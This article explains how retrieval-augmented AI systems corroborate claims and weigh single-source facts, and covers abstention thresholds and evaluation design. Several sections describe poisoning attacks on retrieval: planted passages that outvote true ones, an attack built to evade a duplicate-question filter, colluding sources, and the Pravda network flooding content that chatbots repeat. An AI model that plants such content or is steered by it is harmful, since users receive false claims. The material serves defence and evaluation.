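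But partial credit shouldn't count towards a requirement for two sources. With ρ at 0.3, four articles from the fire chief's press conference have an effective number of 2.1, which would meet the requirement, yet all four are wrong if the chief lied. A system can use the effective number to estimate how probable a claim is, but it should count origins when it applies the two-source requirement.

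## Coordinated flooding and collusion

A vote over retrieved passages is much easier for an attacker to win than a vote over the whole web, which would require outpublishing everyone else who has written about the subject. Only the top-k passages count. Suppose the top ten results for the founding date of Calder Optical Instruments, the invented company used earlier, include three true passages giving 2009, three irrelevant ones giving no date, and four planted ones giving 2011. The false date wins 4 to 3, and a hundred more pages giving 2009 would not change the result if they all ranked eleventh or lower.

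### How few planted pages it takes

Irrelevant passages help the attacker because they cast no vote. Let q be the share of ordinary passages that contain the true answer, and f the number of planted passages in the top-k. If the planted passages push out ordinary ones at random, about q × (k − f) true votes remain, so on average the falsehood wins when

f > q × k / (1 + q)

Shen and colleagues found that 26% of the passages retrieved for news questions contained the answer (q = 0.26). At that rate, when a system retrieves 10 passages (k = 10), three planted pages are enough to outnumber, on average, the genuine passages that contain the answer. Retrieving 50 passages raises the number to 11 only if low-ranked passages contain the answer as often as high-ranked ones, which is unlikely.

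In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, Zou, Geng and colleagues picked a false answer for each target question and added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, although the simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the model. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a single planted text per question was enough to manipulate answers on several datasets.

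Voting protects much less against several planted texts than against one. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested RobustRAG's keyword vote against PoisonedRAG's texts, using Llama 3.1 8B and Natural Questions. The attack succeeded in 27% of cases with one planted document, 46% with two and 83% with five. Two documents made up only 40% of the passages, so the attacker probably won many of those votes because other passages contained no answer. RobustRAG's certificate covers only a limited number of false passages, so it can't help here.

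PoisonedRAG's texts are easy to detect because they closely repeat the user's question, which honest documents rarely do. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed every retrieved document that did this, and PoisonedRAG and two other attacks then succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and dataset. But the team also built an attack that evades this check by not repeating the question. Averaged over the defences they tried, it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

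These experiments all put the planted texts straight into the collection. On the live web, an attacker also has to get pages indexed and ranked, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks work against a commercial search engine.

### The Pravda network

The main real-world example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with no connection to the newspaper of that name. It has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials instead of writing their own. About 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*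 (2025) notes. A program that counts domains as sources could therefore find dozens of sources for a claim with one origin.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether this material reaches users. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Seven of the tools cited its articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

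One interpretation is that the Pravda network is deliberately flooding the web to influence language models. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" argue for that view in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab, in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape models' responses. Its audit found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data, and signs that models had absorbed some of it. A corroboration step offers no direct protection against false content learned in training, because it filters only retrieved passages.

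Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence for grooming. From Manchester and Bern, they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). According to Riddle, the chatbots used such sites more often for questions that had received little coverage elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which searches find few reliable pages. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda citations for one of NewsGuard's prompts, about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

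The 33% and the 5% are hard to compare because the two teams asked different questions. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is also small, and Riddle points out that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method. The two explanations are compatible, since DFRLab's is about what the network's operators intend and Alyukov and colleagues' is about when chatbots cite the sites. In the vote, a gap in coverage lowers the number of true passages and flooding raises the number of false ones, so an attacker does best by flooding a subject with little coverage. Lawfare describes gaps and flooding as working together, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason.

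More recent tests have had mixed results. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That test used ten false claims about topics in the news, so its result is not directly comparable with the 33% figure for Pravda. Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions that two NewsGuard researchers helped write. The questions covered false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that the AI summaries above some search engines' results may call for more caution.

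### Agreement as a sign of attack

A voting system counts agreement in favour of a claim. Some defences instead treat a tight group of similar passages as a sign of attack. The reasoning is that several texts written by one person to push one answer to one question will resemble each other more than ordinary search results do.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues' system, TrustRAG, works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each retrieved document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents that have similar meanings.
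2. A clustering program splits the documents into two groups and flags a group whose members are unusually close together.
3. The program compares the wording of the documents in the flagged group. It discards the group only if the wording also overlaps heavily, so that honest documents are less likely to go out with a single false one.
4. The language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents, and drops those that conflict or are irrelevant. It then answers from its own knowledge or from the documents, whichever it considers more reliable.

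The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, in percent. "Grouping only" leaves out step 4.

| Planted documents | Attack success, ordinary RAG | Attack success, grouping only | Attack success, full TrustRAG | Correct answers, full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 50 | 9 | 82 |
| 2 | 93 | 2 | 1 | 83 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 84 |
| 4 | 98 | 19 | 1 | 85 |
| 5 | 98 | 6 | 2 | 83 |

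Unlike a vote, TrustRAG works at least as well against several planted documents as against one. A single planted document forms no group for the program to find, so most of the protection in the first row comes from the model's own knowledge. The correct answers in the last row must also come mostly from that knowledge, because few or no true documents were left. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any documents, so the test was easy for a system that falls back on what the model already knows. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, while RobustRAG took nearly 12 times as long.

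Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, rely on similarity alone. Their system, RAGDefender, makes no extra model calls. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works in four steps:

1. A clustering program splits the retrieved passages into two groups.
2. The system picks the five most important terms in the passages and counts how many passages contain at least three of them.
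3. If more than half of the passages do, it treats the larger group as false, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that group, N, is the number of passages to remove.
4. It finds the N × (N − 1) / 2 most similar pairs of passages (or one pair, if N is 1). Each passage scores the sum of the squared similarities of its pairs, and the system removes the N passages with the highest scores.

In one test on Natural Questions, Kim and colleagues added 20 planted passages to five ordinary ones and used GPT-4o to answer. With RAGDefender as the defense, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time and 73% of answers were correct. With RobustRAG, the attack succeeded 84% of the time and 18% of answers were correct. In another test, with fewer planted passages that were made less alike, the attack still succeeded only 15% of the time against RAGDefender. RAGDefender did worse in another RAG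 design, BlendedRAG, where it lowered the average attack success rate only from 90% to 62%.

### When the filter removes honest agreement

Suppose a search about Calder Optical Instruments returns five passages. Four are by people who researched the company's history independently, and all four say that Marta Lind founded Calder Optical Instruments in 2009. The fifth is a general article about grinding lenses. If the five key terms are "Marta", "Lind", "founded", "Calder" and "Optical", four of the five passages contain at least three of them. That is more than half, so RAGDefender treats the larger group as false and sets N to 4. The six most similar pairs are all among the four genuine passages, so RAGDefender removes those four and gives the model only the article about lenses.

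If an attacker had planted the four passages with 2011 as the answer, the calculation would be the same, but removing them would be right, so the similarity of the passages can't distinguish the two cases.

This version of RAGDefender also removes at least one passage even when nobody has planted any. It splits the passages into two groups, and the smaller group always has at least one member, so N is at least 1. Kim and colleagues found that this did little harm on Natural Questions, where accuracy without an attack fell by 2% for Gemini and not at all for the other models. But each question in that test came with only one passage that contained the answer and four irrelevant ones, so there was no agreement among honest passages for the filter to remove.

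The similarity figures have the same weakness. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between ordinary ones. Ordinary passages that answer the same question are much more similar to each other. Metales and colleagues compared original news articles with 11 independent reports of the same events and found a typical similarity of 0.84 to 0.94, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites by a language model. A cut-off that catches most rewrites would probably catch some independent reporting too.

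Jung and colleagues measured how this affects TrustRAG's accuracy when the model can't answer from memory. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, with no attack. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The loss persisted when they varied the threshold for a suspicious group from 0.10 to 0.99, so one badly chosen setting doesn't explain it. An operator whose users ask about recent news or internal company files would face the same problem, because the model knows little about either.

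*SeCon-RAG* (2025) filters the collection before the search step picks the top-k, dropping documents that are too close to the centre of a cluster. A safer design might keep one passage from each tight group. Each group's answer, whether honest or planted by an attacker, would then still reach the model, but with one vote instead of several.

### Two sources that agree to lie

Colluding sources don't have to resemble each other. To test this case, Metales and colleagues took pairs of real articles that two outlets had written independently about the same event, and inserted the same false claim into both. This imitates two outlets that coordinate on a false claim but each write their own story.

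A rule that required two copy groups accepted 99% of these lies. The detectors had almost no copying to find and merged only 5 of 513 colluding reports. Removing copies before a model judged the claims barely changed the share of lies accepted, which fell from 62% to 61% for phi4 and stayed at 30% for Llama 3.2. Under this attack, the step hurt Llama 3.2, which accepted fewer true claims once their copies were gone, so lies rose from 23% to 30% of the claims it accepted.

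Requiring more reports of a claim only raises the number of colluders needed. In the team's simulation, a rule that required three reports blocked every colluding lie, because each lie had only two sources. It also blocked three-quarters of the true claims, and a third colluder would have defeated it. Grouping sources more aggressively also reduced acceptance of both lies and true claims. When the simulated detector wrongly merged 30% of independent sources instead of 5%, phi4's acceptance rate fell from 58% to 48% for colluding lies and from 49% to 42% for true claims.

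The two-group rule did much better on the real articles when a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time also had to approve each claim. The combination accepted 12% of the colluding lies, which is about the judge's error rate, so the protection came from the judge's knowledge of which claims were true and not from the counting.

### Ownership and timing

Ownership and publication times may reveal coordination that the text does not, although Metales and colleagues did not test either. Danshyna reports in *Don't ask ChatGPT* that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that one company in Russian-occupied Crimea, TigerWeb, administers the Pravda network. A system with that information can count all 150 of the network's sites as one source, even if every article is worded differently.

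Getting the information took a government agency, though, and a list would have to cover social media accounts as well as websites. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, according to The Decoder. Ownership records are also more useful for showing dependence than independence. Sites with the same owner probably share material, but different registered owners may still be working together.

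Timing can reveal a campaign if a dozen pages about an obscure company appear in the same week after years with none. But an earthquake also produces many reports within hours, and those are honest. Timing is therefore more useful for claims about the past, as in the toaster hoax. The program should use the date a search engine first found a page, because a website's owner can put any date on the page itself. An attacker can get around this by publishing early and waiting, but has to plan ahead and keep the sites running.

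### Limits per domain and the cost of a fake source

A system can also allow only one vote per domain, much as RA-RAG takes only one answer from each source. The attacker in the 4 to 3 example would then need four domains. Four sites like Brownsville's, at $2.99 each, would cost about $12 a month plus domain registration, and the Pravda network already has 150 sites.

The limit would also seldom apply to the pages that AI search engines cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four systems cited a fairly small set of domains repeatedly, but they cited most domains only rarely. About 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. Such text isn't necessarily false, but pages that take little effort to produce are already getting into answers. A strict limit can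 also discard good evidence, since a court's website may hold filings from many separate parties under one domain.

An alternative is to set the requirement by cost instead of number. If each fake source costs an attacker c and the rule requires m sources, an attack costs about

m × c

If websites cost $3 each, an attacker can defeat a two-source rule for $6 and a ten-source rule for only $30, and the ten-source rule rejects far more true claims. Requiring at least one of two sources to be expensive to fake raises the attacker's cost much more. Such a source might be an audited account, a court record or an article in a newspaper that could be sued for printing a lie. A government with a propaganda budget can pay more than a prankster, so the requirement would have to be stricter on subjects that a government has reason to lie about.

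How hard it is to fake corroboration also depends on the claim. An official register would confirm that the Brownsville company exists, but registering a company is cheap, and the entry doesn't show that the company has storage tanks. A property record or an inspection report for the tanks would be much harder to produce.

A reputable source may still be easy to tamper with or impersonate. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The system also has to verify who published a page, for example by checking its domain, because anyone can put a government agency's name at the top of a page.

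## True facts that only one source reports

Justin Elliott's ProPublica article was presumably the only source for his finding that a Texas oil-storage company's website was almost entirely fictional when it was published. A system that requires two sources would not have repeated the finding. Techdirt's reprint should not count as a second source, because it has the same origin. The 15-year-old who noticed the edited photograph in the toaster hoax was probably also the only source at first. A two-source rule would exclude both of these true discoveries, just as it would exclude Germain's made-up hot dog ranking.

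Many true claims appear in only one source. The first report of an event has no second source yet. The minutes of a town council may be the only record of a decision, and only one laboratory may have measured something. A rule that requires two sources blocks all of these claims, however reliable the source is.

### What a two-source rule costs

Metales and colleagues measured this drawback in their simulated news stream by varying how many true claims had only one independent source. The rule accepted a claim once the detector found two copy groups for it.

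| True claims with only one source | True claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

Among true claims, the rule accepts almost exactly those that have a second source. The extra two points in the last row may come from copies that the detector missed and counted as new sources. The rule also accepted 43 to 46% of the copied lies in these runs. The rule that required three reports and counted copies was worse because it accepted every copied lie but only 25% of the true claims.

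A two-source rule can make accepted claims less reliable on average. In the same stream, a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time accepted 90% of the truths and 12% of the copied lies. When a claim also needed support from two copy groups, these figures fell to 44% and 8%. The rule removed about half of the truths the judge had accepted but only a third of the lies, so the share of accepted claims that were false rose from 4% to 6%.

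Using the copy groups to correct the evidence loses far fewer true claims. When phi4 judged each claim from one report per group, it accepted 27 to 29 percentage points fewer copied lies than when it saw every report. It also accepted fewer true claims, by 1 point when 20% of them had a single source and by 2.6 points when 80% did. But phi4 accepts only about half of the true claims even when it sees every report, so this method needs a better judge.

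### The threshold for asserting a claim

An alternative to counting sources is to estimate the probability p that a claim is true and assert it if p is high enough. Let b be the benefit of asserting a true claim and c the cost of asserting a false one, and let abstention be worth zero. The expected value of asserting the claim is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when

p > c / (c + b)

If a false assertion does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for asserting a claim is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. When a claim starts at even odds and is reported by one source that is right 80% of the time, its probability is 80%, so the system should assert it only if a false assertion would do less than four times as much harm as a true one would do good. Relying on that one source may be reasonable for a museum's opening hours but not for the dose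 of a drug.

Each run of the simulation had 500 truths and 171 lies. Adding the two-source rule made the simulated judge assert about 230 fewer truths and about seven fewer lies, so the rule was worthwhile only if one false assertion did at least as much harm as roughly 34 true ones did good.

A developer can put the threshold in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes including an instruction in tests to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. With b = 1 and c = t / (1 − t), the threshold c / (c + b) equals t.

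Models do not follow such instructions precisely, though. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. Across eight sets of maths, science and factual questions, with a target of 10%, it abstained on about 19% of questions and got 68% of its answers right. With a target of 90%, it abstained on about 49% and got 81% of its answers right, nine points short of the target.

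An earlier training method had failed to make models respond to the target at all. For each question, it compared a group of sample answers and divided their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If a group contained only two different rewards, the division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so a mistake counted the same whether the target was 10% or 90%. He and colleagues removed the division and limited the largest penalties by other means.

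Without instructions, a model uses its own confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By the formula above, that threshold would be right only if a false answer did 0.63 times as much harm as a correct one did good. Few operators would choose this value, so a program outside the model should apply the operator's threshold instead.

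The program also needs a source for p, and the model's memory is unreliable for obscure facts. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a lower bound on the error rate of models trained only to predict text. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appeared exactly once with an answer. A fact that only one web page reports may have appeared once in the training data or not at all, so the model is least able to check single-source claims, which most need an independent check.

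### When silence counts against a claim

A claim with one source may also have other sources that could have reported it but did not. Let r be the probability that such a source reports the claim if it is true, and s the probability that it repeats the claim if it is false. If n sources are silent and their silences are independent, then

odds after = odds before × ((1 − r) / (1 − s))ⁿ

Suppose that one source has raised the odds of a claim to 4 to 1, and three others do not mention it.

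| r, if the claim is true | s, if the claim is false | Probability after three silences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% |

In the first three rows, none of the other sources would repeat a falsehood. If each would very probably have reported the claim if it were true, their silence reduces the probability that it is true from 80% to about 10%. If they would hardly ever report such a thing, the probability falls only to about 77%. The last row could describe newspapers that print whatever an agency sends them. They are as likely to repeat a falsehood as a truth, so their silence doesn't change the probability.

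The oil-storage business in Elliott's article claimed to be large enough that trade publications and local newspapers would very likely have mentioned it, so the lack of any mention was strong evidence against its website. If the same publications didn't mention a council's decision to move a bus stop, that would be almost no evidence against a report of it.

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows how misleading a vote can be when it ignores sources that don't assert a claim. In Wu's example, a claim starts with a 20% probability of being true, and each source asserts it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The probability rises to about 39% if two of three sources assert the claim, but falls to about 0.1% if two of six do. A program that counts only supporters gives the claim two votes in both cases. Wu derived this result mathematically and did not test his replacement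 for the vote in a working system.

The calculation applies only if the system consulted the silent sources. Wu points out that a passage the search did not return is absent, not silent. In an ordinary top-k search, most sources are missing because they ranked too low. Even a retrieved passage may come from a longer document that states the claim on another page. To use silence as evidence, the system should choose sources expected to cover the subject, search each by name, and check their full documents.

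Several sources can also be silent for the same reason. If the three newspapers in the third row all take their regional news from one agency, and the agency did not cover the story, their silences count as only one. The odds then fall from 4 to 1.2, which is a probability of 55% rather than the 10% for three independent silences.

The value of r also grows with time. A second newsroom may have a 5% chance of having reported an explosion ten minutes after it happens, and a 70% chance by the next day. The first and third rows of the table could therefore describe the same claim on two consecutive days. An operator could estimate r from past stories that turned out to be true, by measuring how often each source carried them within an hour, a day and a week of the first report. The operator should recheck a claim that looked acceptable on the first day, because continued silence from other sources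 can make it much less likely to be true.

### True answers with unequal support

Sources about a different subject may also appear to contradict a lone true source. A search for Michael Jordan's year of birth mostly returns pages about the basketball player, who was born in 1963. If one page correctly gives 1956 for the professor of the same name, a majority vote discards that year.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a dataset called RAMDocs to test such cases. It has 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. For each question, they added up to two documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. The average question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents. A system gets credit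 only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

Their own system, MADAM-RAG, works as follows:

1. A separate model instance, or agent, reads each document and answers the question from it alone.
2. Another call, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with an explanation. It can keep two different answers if they concern different people.
3. Each agent reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
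4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the aggregator gives the final answer.

The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions that each system answered completely correctly. Astute RAG, an earlier system, groups the documents by whether they agree with each other and with the model's own knowledge, then answers from the most reliable group.

| Model | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
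|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

All the scores are low, and the gain for Llama is too small to mean much with 500 questions. Astute RAG's result with GPT-4o-mini shows the danger of picking one consistent group when several answers are valid.

Wang and colleagues then tested unequal support without any false documents. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, kept one document for the first answer, and increased the number for the second from one to three. Although every added document was true and relevant, ordinary RAG's accuracy fell by up to 8%, probably because the model dropped the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less, because the agent with the only document for an answer could keep giving that answer.

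The same protection covers a lone false document, since its agent can also defend its answer. In another test, two valid answers had one document each, and the researchers added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. The accuracy of ordinary RAG and Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it did better than both. Further rounds of debate made its answers on RAMDocs slightly more precise but tended to drop a few valid ones.

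These models all date from 2024. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports practical gains from explicitly locating the conflicting claims before repairing the set. A system that has to keep true facts found in only one source should at least check whether two claims concern the same person, place and date before it rejects the one with fewer sources.

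### Calibrating the decision to abstain

A claim that only one source reports often has nothing to contradict it, and a system can easily count this as agreement. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) prevents this in its instructions for scoring a set of documents. If fewer than two documents make comparable statements about a fact, the set gets no consistency score, instead of the top score for having no contradictions. A corroboration program could likewise label such a claim "uncorroborated".

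Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep separate lists of passages that support and refute a claim. They set the cut-off for each list with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to control how often a set misses what it should contain. For the support list it works like this:

1. Collect claims for which people have marked the supporting passages.
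2. Have an NLI model score how strongly each passage supports its claim, and record the highest score among the marked passages.
3. Set the cut-off so that about 90% of these claims have a marked passage that reaches it. With 99 claims, the cut-off is the 90th-highest of the recorded scores.
4. For a new claim, put every passage that reaches the cut-off on the support list.

The refutation list has its own cut-off. If both lists are empty, the system abstains. If only one has passages, the system picks that side. If both do, the system picks the side whose best passage is stronger, or abstains if the two passages are too close in strength.

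If the retrieved passages include real support for a claim, the support list is guaranteed to contain at least one such passage at least 90% of the time, provided that new claims resemble the labelled ones. On VitaminC, which pairs claims with conflicting revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs, the support list included a marked passage for 92.1% of claims, and the refutation list did for 92.9%. On FEVER, another set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the figures were only 83.3% and 81.5%, even with cut-offs from FEVER itself. Jenkins and Cardei attribute the lower figures to differences between groups of Wikipedia pages.

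The method does not require two sources, so it can keep a true claim that only one source reports, but it can keep a false one just as easily. It would have returned "supported" for Germain's ranking on its first day. Jenkins and Cardei stress that their guarantee covers whether evidence is in the list, not whether the claim is true.

The guarantee also doesn't cover abstention. On FEVER, 519 of 1,500 claims lacked sufficient evidence. The system abstained on 72.8% of these, and 73.3% of its abstentions were correct. It did much worse in a small live test, where it retrieved passages for 60 questions, wrote answers and split them into 194 claims. The passages contained no evidence either way for 142 of those claims, and the system did not abstain on any of them.

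Most of the 194 claims were unusual, such as the model's remarks that information was missing, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. The low cut-off probably contributed too. The live test used the VitaminC cut-off, which required a support probability of only about 8% for a passage to join the list, compared with about 60% for the FEVER cut-off. A low cut-off rarely misses real evidence, but it counts almost any passage as evidence, so the lists are seldom empty. An operator who wants a dependable abstention rule has to calibrate it on questions from the system's own users, including questions that the collection cannot answer.

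### Assert, attribute, search again or abstain

When only one source reports a claim, a system can attribute it instead of asserting it or abstaining: "According to the company's own website, it has 28 million barrels of storage. No independent source was found." This statement is accurate even if the storage figure is wrong. The user learns less than from a confirmed fact, but is less likely to be misled than if the system had asserted the claim outright.

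Suppose that asserting a true claim is worth 1 and asserting a false one costs 9. Suppose also that attribution is worth 0.6 if the claim is true and costs 2 if it is false. These numbers are only an illustration. The expected values are then:

| Probability that the claim is true | Assert | Attribute | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.00 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0 |

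With these values, attribution is the best of the three between about 77% and 95%. Many true facts that only one decent source reports would fall in that range.

Attribution reduces the harm only if the reader uses it. The sentence should name the original source, not a site that reprinted it, and mention any interest the source has in the claim. "According to Thomas Germain's personal website" would have warned most readers about the hot dog ranking. If the answer goes to another program that places an order or pays a bill, the warning may have no effect. A false attributed claim then does as much harm as a false assertion, so the system should use the full threshold.

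Searching again is worthwhile if the result could change the decision. Take a claim with an 80% probability of being true, where attribution has a value of 0.08, and suppose the system can check a register that never lists false claims. If the register lists 90% of true claims of this kind, the check has a 72% chance of confirming the claim, which the system can then assert for a value of 1. Otherwise the probability drops to 29% and the system abstains. Checking therefore has an expected value of 0.72, a gain of 0.64. If the register lists only 5% of such claims, the gain is about 0.02, which may be too small to justify the search.

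A second search should look for other origins, such as a court's own site, because a query that repeats the claim's wording will mostly find copies. Searching longer can lead a system to answer when it should have stopped. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared search methods on tens of thousands of documents and included questions that the documents did not answer. Systems that searched once declined to answer these, while those that kept searching could commit to an unsupported answer. The program should limit the number of searches and apply the same threshold after the last one as after the first.

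The system should abstain if the probability that the claim is true is still too low and attributing the claim to its source would do harm. Abstaining is more useful if the system also tells the user what it found, which sources it checked, and what would settle the question. For recent events, the system can also schedule another check. Metales and colleagues recommend a judge that can return "not enough independent evidence yet" and wait.

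### When one authoritative record is enough

Sometimes a second source would add nothing. The company register is the authority on when Calder Optical Instruments, the invented company from earlier sections, was incorporated. Any newspaper or directory that gives the date correctly got it, directly or indirectly, from the register or from the company's own papers. If such a register is wrong about one date in 200, its entry raises the odds that the date is correct from even to 199 to 1, or 99.5%. That is enough unless a false answer does at least 199 times as much harm as a true one does good.

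One record should be enough if it meets four conditions:

- The body that keeps the record makes the fact true, as a court does with its own judgment, or has direct responsibility for recording it.
- The claim goes no further than the record. The register can establish when someone incorporated Calder, but not when Marta Lind started the business.
- The system obtained the record from the body itself, and not from a page that claims to quote it.
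- The record is the current version and applies to the right place.

A register that accepts whatever applicants file is authoritative about what they filed but not about whether it is true, a limit that is easy to overlook. Similarly, a court filing proves only that someone made an accusation. In these cases, the system can assert the narrow claim ("the company reported 850 employees") but must treat the broader claim, that the company has 850 employees, as uncorroborated.

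Existing tests show little about how well systems apply such conditions. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which uses three common question sets, acknowledges that real conflicts may depend on authority, publication date, jurisdiction, and which kinds of evidence rank above others. An operator will probably have to list the authoritative bodies for each subject and the types of claim each can settle.

### Testing for both kinds of error

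A system that never answers will never assert a false claim, and one that asserts everything will never refuse a true one. A test therefore has to measure both errors on the same system with the same settings. The test could work as follows:

1. Write a collection of documents about invented people and companies, as Metales and colleagues did, so that no model can answer from memory. Give each source a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of covering each subject. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability for every claim.
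2. Include true claims with one, two and three origins. Include false claims in a single document, in copies, in freshly worded floods and from colluding sources. Add questions that the collection cannot answer.
3. Match the single-source truths and single-document lies for style and length, so that a system can't tell them apart by the writing.
4. Set all thresholds on a separate set of claims, then leave them alone.
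5. Run every question and record whether the final output asserts the claim, attributes it or abstains. Record the number of searches as a cost.
6. Repeat the test with 20%, 50% and 80% of the true claims having a single source.

The two main results are

false claims asserted = lies asserted / all lies

single-source truths refused = single-source truths on which the system abstained / all single-source truths

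Attributed claims should have their own column, with true and false claims counted separately. If they were counted as assertions, a system that carefully attributed false claims would score as badly as one that stated them as fact. If they were counted as abstentions, a system could repeat every false claim with attribution and still get a perfect score. The first rate should also be reported separately for each kind of attack, since an average could hide a total failure against collusion.

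Changing the assertion threshold gives a series of these pairs for each system. Two systems can then be compared by how many single-source truths each refuses when both assert the same share of false claims, such as 5%. With 400 claims in a group, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that two systems differ.

Removing the hard cases from an evaluation would spoil the measurement. Wu acknowledges that his evaluation excluded every case in which the right output was that no reason could be determined, so it could not measure the value of abstaining. The VitaminC test has a similar gap, because every claim in it comes with evidence for or against it.

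Invented documents are tidier than the web, so a second test should use real first reports. For each claim in a news archive, the tester hides everything published after the first report and runs the system on what remains. Later coverage then shows which claims were true. A person needs to investigate the claims that nobody ever confirmed or refuted, because dropping them would exclude true claims that only one source ever reported.
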